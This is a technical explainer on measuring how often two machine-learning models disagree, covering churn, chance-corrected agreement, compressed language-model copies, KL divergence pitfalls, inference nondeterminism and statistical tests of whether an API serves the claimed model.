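Two models can match in accuracy, loss and calibration error and still give different answers for the same input. The disagreement rate, which many researchers call churn, measures how often this happens. It is a function-space comparison, meaning it uses only the models' outputs, so it works for models of different designs and for commercial models whose weights are secret. It also needs no labels.

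### The procedure

1. Choose a probe set, the fixed set of inputs on which to compare the models. Recent inputs from the intended use are usually a better choice than an old test set.
2. Run both models on every input and record their answers. If a model's answers vary between attempts, run it twice to find out how often it disagrees with itself.
3. Divide the number of inputs with different answers by the size of the probe set.
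4. Retrain each recipe with new seeds, and compute the disagreement rate between reruns on the same probe set.
5. Read the disputed inputs.

Comparing the rate with the disagreement between reruns shows whether it is large or small, as with the hospital's two X-ray classifiers. The precision of the estimate also depends on the size of the probe set. With 1,000 inputs and a rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. Even if two models agree on all 1,000 inputs, their true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

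Reading the disputed inputs is also a quick way to find out which model is more accurate. Only disputed inputs affect the accuracy gap, so with 10,000 inputs and a disagreement rate of 5%, an expert can measure the gap on the whole probe set by labeling the 500 disputed ones. Ideally, the expert doesn't know which model gave which answer.

### What two reruns disagree about

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained each of several image classifiers ten times with different seeds. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet was 76.0% accurate, and two runs disagreed on 15.2% of the test images on average. The disagreement rate was 5.9% among images that a run classified correctly and 44.8% among those it got wrong. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 2.6% and 53.8%.

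| Outcome for two runs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Exactly one right | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| Disagreement rate | 5.7% | 15.2% |

On ImageNet, both runs were wrong in about two-fifths of their disagreements. For more than half of the images that one run misclassified, the other run predicted the same wrong class.

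### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so it is hard to compare the agreement between two weak models with that between two strong ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) addressed this with error consistency, a measure they designed for comparing image classifiers with people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation.

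Two models match in correctness on an example if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share of matches is

c(exp) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency expresses the observed share, c(obs), as a fraction of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (c(obs) − c(exp)) / (1 − c(exp)).

Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of examples. If the observed figure is 94%, κ, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The same 94% can give a very different κ at other accuracies.

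| Accuracy of both models | Matches expected by chance | κ if they match on 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58.0% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| 97% | 94.2% | −0.03 |

In the last row, the two models have no errors in common, because each is wrong on 3% of examples and they differ in correctness on 6%.

Correcting for chance reverses the comparison between the two sets of reruns above. The ImageNet runs disagree almost three times as often as the CIFAR-10 runs, but their errors overlap more relative to chance, with a κ of about 0.76 compared with 0.57. Estimating how many users will see a changed answer still requires the raw disagreement rate, which is 15.2% for the ImageNet runs.

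Published kappas aren't always comparable. Van der Wal and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.5 between language models trained with different seeds, but they measured agreement on the chosen answers, whereas error consistency measures only agreement on whether each answer is right.

### A chance-adjusted measure for language models

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. It also ignores probabilities, so two models that give an option 51% and 49% can count as opposites, while two that give it 99% and 51% count as the same. Goel and colleagues propose a measure for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA, that accounts for both. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

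observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o.

The chance level assumes that each model gives the correct option its average probability, m₁ or m₂, and spreads the remainder evenly over the others:

chance = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

Like error consistency, CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). If questions have four options and both models assign the correct one an average probability of 0.7, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.25. If only the models' answers are available, one can assign each chosen option a probability of 1. For questions with two options, CAPA then equals error consistency.

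CAPA can't show whether two models are identical. Suppose a model always gives probability 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three. The observed agreement between two copies of this model is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, which equals the chance level, so their CAPA is zero. Someone deciding whether models are interchangeable should also compute the disagreement rate or KL divergence, which are zero for identical models.

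Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study 130 language models from a public leaderboard. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in many subjects, and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy, so stronger models' errors overlapped more, even after the correction for chance.

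Higher confidence alone can raise CAPA, but the trend also appeared with other similarity measures. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Switching to another supplier's model may therefore remove fewer shared errors than expected, at least among models like these, from early 2025 or earlier.

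### Why checkpoints can't replace reruns

Using several checkpoints of one run as the baseline takes less compute than retraining, but Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, gave early evidence that it would make the baseline too small. They trained convolutional networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10. Checkpoints of one run had similar weights and mostly gave the same answers. Fully trained networks with different starting weights disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other.

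Fort and colleagues made variants of finished networks, for example by switching off random units or by adding noise based on the last steps of training. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's. To compare networks of different accuracy, the researchers divided the disagreement rate by the error rate. The difference in this ratio between the variants and independently trained networks was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

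Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan wanted to explain why averaging the predictions of separately trained networks works so well, and they concluded that different starting weights lead to different functions. Summers and Dinneen later found that changing one bit of one starting weight causes nearly as much disagreement, so the starting points don't have to be far apart.

The effect of the random seed on disagreement seems to depend on the training setup. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times per condition. On CPUs, the runs disagreed on 8.0% of images when everything varied and on 5.7% when they shared their starting weights. When they also saw the same data in the same order, they agreed on every image. On GPUs, rounding differences alone made the runs disagree on 3.7% of images. A baseline that includes only hardware noise could therefore understate the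 disagreement from ordinary retraining by about half.

### Why disagreement can equal the error rate

The disagreement rate of two equally accurate models can be anything from zero to twice their error rate, but in many experiments it is close to the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate samples of data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the two rates are nearly equal even when both networks train on the same examples and differ only in their random seeds. If this were always true, one could estimate a model's error rate without labeled test data by training it twice and measuring how often the two versions disagree.

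The equality follows if the runs are calibrated as a group, which Jordan's shortcut for seed noise also assumes. With two classes, a single run then has an average error rate of 2q(1 − q) on the inputs that a share q of runs label positive, as derived for that shortcut. Two independent runs disagree on such an input when one labels it positive and the other negative, which has the same probability, q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

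Suppose 80% of runs label each of 100 inputs positive, and 80 of the inputs are actually positive. A run will get an average of 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 32 inputs wrong, and two runs will disagree on an average of 32. In effect, the correct label behaves like another run's answer. The error and disagreement rates are equal across the group, but they needn't be equal for any one input. If 80% of runs are right about an input, the error rate on it is 20%, but two runs still disagree about it 32% of the time.

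The argument extends to any number of classes, and Jordan gives a short proof. Let q(k) be the share of runs that choose class k for an input. Two runs both choose k with probability q(k)². If the runs are calibrated for each class, the probability that a run chooses k and is correct has the same average over inputs. Adding up the classes shows that two runs agree with each other as often as one run agrees with the correct labels.

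For two classes, the equality also determines error consistency (κ), which is (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2e) at an error rate of e, or 0.44 when e is 10%. A κ below 0.5 between two models may therefore be no lower than the κ between two reruns of the same recipe.

Exact calibration isn't necessary. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a calibration error computed from the runs' votes. For each vote share q, this error measures the difference between q and how often the classes that received that share are correct. They tested this with groups of 100 ResNets, each trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

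| What differed between runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Calibration error of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

Across the networks and datasets in the study, runs trained on the same data typically had an error rate between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. The proof concerns the average over many runs, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why a single pair is usually so close to that average.

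### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using the argument to avoid labelling is circular. The argument requires the group of runs to be calibrated on the data in question, and checking this requires labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after seeing a draft of the criticism.

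A group of runs that is calibrated on one dataset may not stay calibrated on others. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They added test images in order of how much the networks disagreed about them, and all three of their calibration measures got worse as disagreement rose. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the networks disagree most or the data differs from the training set, which is when a warning would be most useful.

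In their experiments, the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between them levelled off even as the calibration measures worsened, so disagreement can still be informative. Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for the two rates to be equal, since overconfident votes on some inputs can offset underconfident votes on others. Agreement-on-the-line, a relation between disagreement and accuracy on shifted data, builds on patterns of this kind.

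The reruns by Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that the equality can fail badly even on an ordinary test set.

| Dataset | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| iNaturalist (photographs of species) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

Estimating the error rate from disagreement would have worked well for the first two datasets, but it would have missed more than a third of the errors on ImageNet. Both runs gave the same wrong answer on 13.3% of ImageNet images, which doesn't count as disagreement. Wrong labels are one possible cause, since every run can give the same sensible answer and be marked wrong. It is safer to check that disagreement equals error on a labelled sample from the same source before relying on it.

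### Distances between numerical predictions

Two models that predict a number almost never give exactly the same output, so their disagreement rate would be close to 100%. The usual replacement is the root-mean-square (RMS) distance between their predictions f and g on N inputs:

D = √( (1/N) Σ (f(x) − g(x))² ).

Like the disagreement rate, the RMS difference D between two models' predictions has limits that depend on their accuracy. It is at least the difference between their RMS errors and at most the sum. If both models have the same RMS error E, and their errors average zero and have correlation ρ, then D = E√(2(1 − ρ)). Even when ρ is 0.99, D is about 14% of E.

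Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, used this distance to compare forecasts of the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for stocks in the S&P 500 index. They trained each of the 12 combinations of four network designs and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) with 13 seeds, and compared the predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. The average errors were close. After correction for multiple tests, only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly in error, and 31 passed an equivalence test at one of several exploratory margins.

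To test whether the recipes produced different predictions, Cortesi and colleagues computed W, the average distance between runs of the same recipe, and C, the average distance between runs of different recipes. They divided C by the average of the two recipes' W values. The table shows the results for Adam and Muon, in standardised units in which the typical forecast error is about 0.63.

| Network design | W, Adam | W, Muon | C | C / average W | C / larger W |
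|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 | 1.35 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

The last column is a stricter comparison, because one very stable recipe can inflate the ordinary ratio. If two recipes had the same average predictions but W values of 0.0119 and 0.0749, the values for the fully connected network with Muon and SGD, C would be about 0.054, the root mean square of the two. The ordinary ratio would be 1.24 even though the averages are identical. The stricter ratio would be 0.72, so a stricter ratio below one doesn't prove that two recipes are alike.

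The stricter ratio was above 1 in nine of the 12 comparisons of two optimizers within a design, but its whole 95% interval was above 1 in only four. In many of these comparisons, therefore, changing the optimizer did not have a clearly larger effect than rerunning the noisier of the two.

### The matched-start test

In a second experiment, the researchers gave all three optimizers the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They did this with three sets of starting weights per design, for a total of 36 runs. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, networks trained with different optimizers from the same start were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as networks trained with either optimizer from different starts. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer, where the ratio was 1.01.

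The models' predictions differed by 5.0% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In the most extreme case, two fully connected networks, one trained with SGD and the other with Adam, had RMS errors 0.00002 apart, but the distance between their predictions was 0.059.

These ratios overstate how much a change of optimizer adds to the effect of an ordinary retraining. For the fully connected network with Adam and Muon, the distance between optimizers was 0.055, almost the same as in the first experiment. The ratio rose from 1.35 to 7.8 because the larger distance between reruns fell from 0.040 to 0.007. That drop probably occurred in large part because every run now used the same data order. The ratio from the first experiment is the better guide for a team whose retraining changes the data order. Each optimizer also kept its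 own learning rate and weight decay, so the experiment compares whole training recipes.

### What the differences cost in trading

Cortesi and colleagues then used one trained network per recipe to sort the stocks by predicted volatility every day and divide them into five equal portfolios. Turnover is the share of a portfolio that has to be replaced each day. In the held-out period from May 2020 to December 2024, the fully connected networks trained with SGD and Muon gave these results for the most volatile fifth of stocks:

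| | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio (yearly return divided by volatility, before costs) | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| Daily turnover | 16.5% | 10.7% |

If replacing a holding cost 0.1% of its value, the extra trading with SGD would cost about 1.5% of the portfolio per year. This cost can't be seen in the forecasting error. Muon led to the least trading for the fully connected network, and SGD did for the convolutional and LSTM networks. Each recipe was used to train only one network, so some of the difference in turnover may come from the seed. That doesn't matter to someone choosing between two finished networks, because they will trade with one of those networks and not with the average of its recipe.

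### How the choice of probe set changes the rate

The disagreement rate between two models depends on the mix of inputs in the probe set. Suppose two models disagree on 2% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones. Their disagreement rate is 4.8% if a tenth of the probe set is hard and 16% if half of it is. A published rate therefore can't serve as the baseline for a different probe set. If some groups of inputs are rare but important, such as images from an uncommon scanner, it is better to compute their rate separately, because common inputs dominate the overall rate.

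### Near-ties and hidden differences in confidence

Some disagreements come from tiny differences in probability. If one model gives two classes 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, they predict different classes, although each probability differs by only two points. A model's lead is the gap between its two highest probabilities. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models can predict different classes only if the total difference between their probabilities exceeds the smaller of their leads.

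They also define a softer measure, which divides each model's probabilities by its highest one, adds up the absolute differences between the two models, and halves the sum. The near-tie above counts as 0.04 instead of 1. On ImageNet, the average was 35.0%, more than twice the disagreement rate, so the reruns differed in much more than which of two close classes came first. But this average includes inputs on which the runs agree, so checking whether the disputed inputs are near-ties requires looking at the leads on those inputs.

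Making a model more confident is a poor way to reduce disagreement. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues added a penalty for uncertain predictions, disagreement on ImageNet fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%, while the ECE rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Training two networks side by side, with a penalty on the KL divergence between their predictions, worked better. When they kept one network from each pair, networks from independent runs disagreed on 11.5% of images, with an accuracy of 76.7% and an ECE of 2.4 points. Training in pairs doubles the compute required, but it may be worthwhile for a model that will need to be replaced often.

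Two networks that rarely disagree can also differ in confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained 100 small networks to distinguish two classes from CIFAR-10. For each network, they compared the distribution of the differences between its two logits with the same distribution for the average of the other 99 networks. Their measure is the share of the network's values they had to trim before a statistical test no longer detected a difference between the two distributions. Two networks with similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average could differ on this measure, and one had many more uncertain predictions.

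### Disagreement and the better model

The disagreement rate is symmetric, so it can't show which model is better. Suppose an old model has 90% accuracy, and three possible replacements each disagree with it on 5% of inputs. The first corrects an error whenever they disagree and reaches 95%. The second introduces an error whenever they disagree and falls to 85%. The third corrects and introduces errors equally often and stays at 90%. Labels for the disputed 5% are enough to tell the three apart.

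## Comparing a language model with a compressed or altered copy

Users of a compressed language model usually expect it to behave like the original. Quantization saves memory by storing the weights at lower precision, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16, and pruning does so by removing individual weights or whole layers. A company that serves another developer's model may also compress it, change its settings or replace it with a cheaper model without telling customers. In all these cases, it matters both how well the copy performs and how closely it matches the original.

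A compressed copy normally keeps the original's vocabulary, so one can compare the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token. This reveals much smaller changes than comparing their final answers.

### Counting flips

Counting flips requires running both models on the same labelled questions with the same prompts and settings. A gain is a question that only the copy gets right, and a loss is one that only the original gets right. The flip rate is the number of gains and losses divided by the number of questions.

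Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit models with copies made by six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The only scheme with few flips kept 8 bits per weight and left the activations at 16 bits. As they pruned more of the last layers from a Llama 2 model, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU hardly changed at first, but flips rose almost linearly.

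Harder tests produced more flips. With one 4-bit scheme, the flip rate was 8–16% on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. The flip rate leaves out questions that both models get wrong with different answers. Including them would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%.

A flip rate of zero can be misleading too. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested two small models that answered "true" to every question in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both had 62.2% accuracy, the share of questions for which "true" is correct, and no flips at any precision down to about 2 bits. It is worth checking how often a model gives each answer before taking a low flip rate as a sign of a faithful copy.

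### Measuring KL divergence token by token

If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the copy gives it q(t), the KL divergence at one position is

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over the vocabulary.

Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or 0.023 nats. For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly half the average squared difference in log-probability, so changing every probability by about 10% gives about 0.005 nats, and changing them by 20% gives about 0.02.

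The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use, and let the original write the answers.
2. Run the original over each prompt and answer, and store its probabilities at every position in the answer.
3. Run the copy over exactly the same text.
4. Calculate the KL at each position, and report the average along with a high percentile.

Both models must process the same text. If each generated its own answer, they would soon be predicting from different contexts, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of compression.

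Storing a probability for every token in a 248,320-token vocabulary takes about 485 kilobytes per position. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) reduce this to 480 bytes by keeping only the 60 most likely tokens. They rescale each model's top 60 probabilities to add up to one. If a token from the original's list is missing from the copy's, they give it a fixed log-probability of −10, because a probability of zero would make the divergence infinite.

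Qamar and colleagues prefer the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-token example it is 0.1, so a tenth of the probability has moved. The distance always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a few very unlikely tokens can dominate KL. Qamar and colleagues compared two 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, one that used the same 4-bit format throughout and one that kept sensitive parts at higher precision.

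| 4-bit copy | Accuracy | Flips | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | 32.2% | 2.5% | 0.055 |
| Uniform precision | 32.1% | 2.9% | 0.221 |

The uniform copy's distance was four times as large, although accuracy and flips hardly differed. Qamar and colleagues measured this distance over the whole vocabulary at a single position after each prompt, so part of it may come from tokens that don't affect the choice of answer.

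### Why perplexity can miss the change

Dutta and colleagues warn that perplexity can hide symmetric noise in the log-probabilities because the noise averages out. However, it cannot cancel completely on text sampled from the original model. On such text, the average of ln p − ln q is the KL divergence, which is never negative, and the copy's expected loss is higher than the original's by exactly that amount. On text that people wrote, some of the copy's changes may raise the probability it gives to the actual next token, so its loss can stay level or even fall while its predictions move away from the original's.

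### Why gains and losses nearly balance

One might expect compression to make a model lose far more correct answers than it gains. A model that is right more often than wrong has more correct answers to lose, and when it changes a wrong answer on a four-option question, only one of the three other options is correct.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, their term for the lead of a model's first choice over its second. Answers with small margins change most easily, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

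Suppose the original model got 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, the copy would get 30 of those wrong and change about 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If a third of those changes were to the correct option, the copy would gain about 18 right answers and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. If half were, it would gain about 26 and accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. Dutta and colleagues report that the share is typically above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. The gains and losses therefore cancel only approximately, but closely enough that the change in accuracy does not reveal most of the flips.

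Before compressing a model, a team could also calculate the original's margins on its own questions and check the answers with the smallest margins first, since those are most at risk of changing.

### Does a smaller distance mean a better copy?

Dutta and colleagues found that KL and flips rank compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981. They argue that higher values of either also indicate worse writing. Their evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 rated out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. All five compressed copies of Yi 34B also scored below their original.

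The ratings were noisy, however. One compressed copy of Llama 2 13B scored 0.35 points above its original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's ratings. All copies of a model are also compared with a single score for the original, so if that score were too high by chance, every copy would look worse. Dutta and colleagues also read a sample of the 70B model's answers and found that the compressed copies made more mistakes and followed instructions less reliably, though they acknowledge that this reading was subjective.

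Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can help someone choose among compressed copies of one model. They evaluated 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. Across all copies, those with higher KL tended to have lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, and neither was statistically significant. Thirteen other measures, including perplexity and the share of tokens on which the models agreed, showed the same pattern.

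Nikolić and colleagues chose the boundary of the near-original group partly by looking for a range without a significant correlation, which could have favoured this result. But when they took every copy with at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. These groups contained just 18 and 22 copies, so a correlation would have to be between 0.4 and 0.5 in size to be significant, and a weaker link could exist. The scores within these groups also vary little, and some of that variation is benchmark noise. The results show that KL is a poor guide for choosing among good copies, but they don't prove that KL and score are unrelated.

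### Volume and direction

A short identity explains how KL can track flips so closely and still fail to predict scores. Suppose the original gets R of N questions right, and the copy has g gains and l losses. Let V = g + l be the number of flips, and f = g/V the share of them that are gains. The copy then gets R + g − l questions right. Since g = fV and l = (1 − f)V, its score is

(R + V(2f − 1))/N.

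Nikolić and colleagues call V the volume of the disagreement and f its direction. If the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and there are 80 flips, 45% of them gains, the copy has 36 gains and 44 losses, so it gets 692 questions right, or 69.2%.

| Flips in 1,000 questions | Share that are gains | Copy's score (original: 70.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 69.8% |
| 80 | 45% | 69.2% |
| 80 | 50% | 70.0% |
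| 80 | 60% | 71.6% |
| 200 | 45% | 68.0% |

A copy with few flips can't score much worse than the original on the same test, but with 80 flips the change in score depends on whether gains or losses are more common. A split of 36 to 44 is well within chance on McNemar's test.

Among the near-original copies, KL rose with the number of flips (correlations of +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral). It was not significantly correlated with the share of flips that were gains (−0.14 and −0.41). Among heavily compressed copies, KL predicted quality because large changes were usually harmful.

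KL was no more useful for predicting which copy would solve an individual problem. Nikolić and colleagues compared pairs of Qwen copies on the programming problems that only one copy in the pair solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42–49% of the time. They suggest this is because many different programs can solve the same problem, so departing from the original's tokens isn't necessarily an error.

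Whether this is a weakness depends on what the copy is for. Someone who wants the most capable copy should use KL to exclude damaged ones, then compare the rest on real tasks. But if existing prompts and software need to keep working as before, there is good reason to prefer the copy with the lowest KL, even if its task scores are no higher.

### When the computed KL is wrong

KL divergence is never negative, but software sometimes returns negative values for nearly identical models. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, trace this to rounding. When two distributions are close, the divergence between them is very small, but the usual formula computes it by adding much larger positive and negative terms.

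For example, the original might give each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the copy gives them 0.5003 and 0.4997. The true KL is about 0.00000018. A common 16-bit format rounds the copy's probabilities to about 0.50049 and 0.49976, which add up to more than one. With these rounded values, the formula gives −0.00024 even if the rest of the arithmetic is exact.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two 8-bit copies of it, using 16-bit calculations. PyTorch's standard function underestimated the average KL by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and it returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves the other errors in place. A corrected function still overestimated the averages by 16.5% and 4.4%, because the probabilities are already rounded when it receives them.

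The remedy is to start from the logits. Let δ(t) be the original's logit for token t minus the copy's. The log-ratio of their probabilities is

w(t) = δ(t) − ln Σ q(u) exp(δ(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The divergence is then

KL = Σ q(t) [w(t) exp(w(t)) − exp(w(t)) + 1].

The new sum equals the usual formula because q(t) exp(w(t)) is p(t), and the added terms sum to Σ q − Σ p, which is zero. Every term in the new sum is zero or positive, so large terms no longer cancel. Yang and colleagues calculate q in 64-bit precision and use special functions for values near zero. Their method matched the high-precision reference on every token.

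These errors matter most for the best copies. When Yang and colleagues quantized one layer at a time to find the most sensitive layers, the standard function returned a negative average KL for 24 of the 28. These rounding errors probably don't explain Nikolić and colleagues' result, because the share of tokens on which the models agreed also failed to predict scores among near-original copies, and calculating that share doesn't involve KL.

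### Differences without any change to the weights

The same weights can give different outputs on different runs, even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. As in training, rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025; quoted in Willison, 2025) identifies varying batch size as the main cause in commercial services. Batch size changes with server load, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model.

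In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, in each of three number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, and BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points for two of the models.

| Test and model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
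|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME 2024, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The DeepSeek model also writes long chains of reasoning, and one different token early on can change everything after it. In one example of the top-margin effect, rounding differences gave two tokens probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the model produced a different word.

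A comparison with a compressed copy needs a baseline, because the original's own outputs can change with how it is run. The baseline is the flips and KL between two runs of the original, with different batch sizes, on the hardware that will serve the copy. Yang and colleagues compared one unchanged model with and without reusing stored results for earlier tokens. The KL between the two was about 0.001 in BF16 and 0.00002 in FP16. A copy's KL of 0.001 in BF16 may therefore be no larger than the effect of running the original differently.

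Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for greedy decoding. Otherwise, they recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the average with error bars. Special software can make the calculation independent of batch size, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version by He.

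### Testing whether a served model is the claimed one

Customers who use a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a provider's computers, often receive only text. They can't calculate KL directly, but they can test whether the provider's answers come from the same distribution as the original's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the following procedure:

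1. Send the same set of prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and sample about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Add the average count for pairs from the API to the average for pairs from the trusted copy, and subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.
4. Shuffle the labels "API" and "trusted copy" many times and recalculate, to see how large the result can get by chance.

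If both sources produce the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sources match at 9. The result is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

In simulations with 25 prompts, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, fine-tuning and watermarking. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (services offering a particular model) for Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either precision and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

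A flag doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between instances of the same model running on different software. It also reports power below 0.2 for detecting quantized versions of smaller models, much lower than Gao and colleagues found.

Honest providers also choose different sampling temperatures, hidden system prompts and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these choices from real substitution by scoring each answer with a local copy of the claimed model. The score is

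z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ v),

where the sums run over the answer's tokens, s is minus the log-probability of the token that appeared, H is the value of s that the model would expect at that position, and v is its variance. Honest settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3, which the claimed model would rarely write. The threshold for this count comes from local runs with 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

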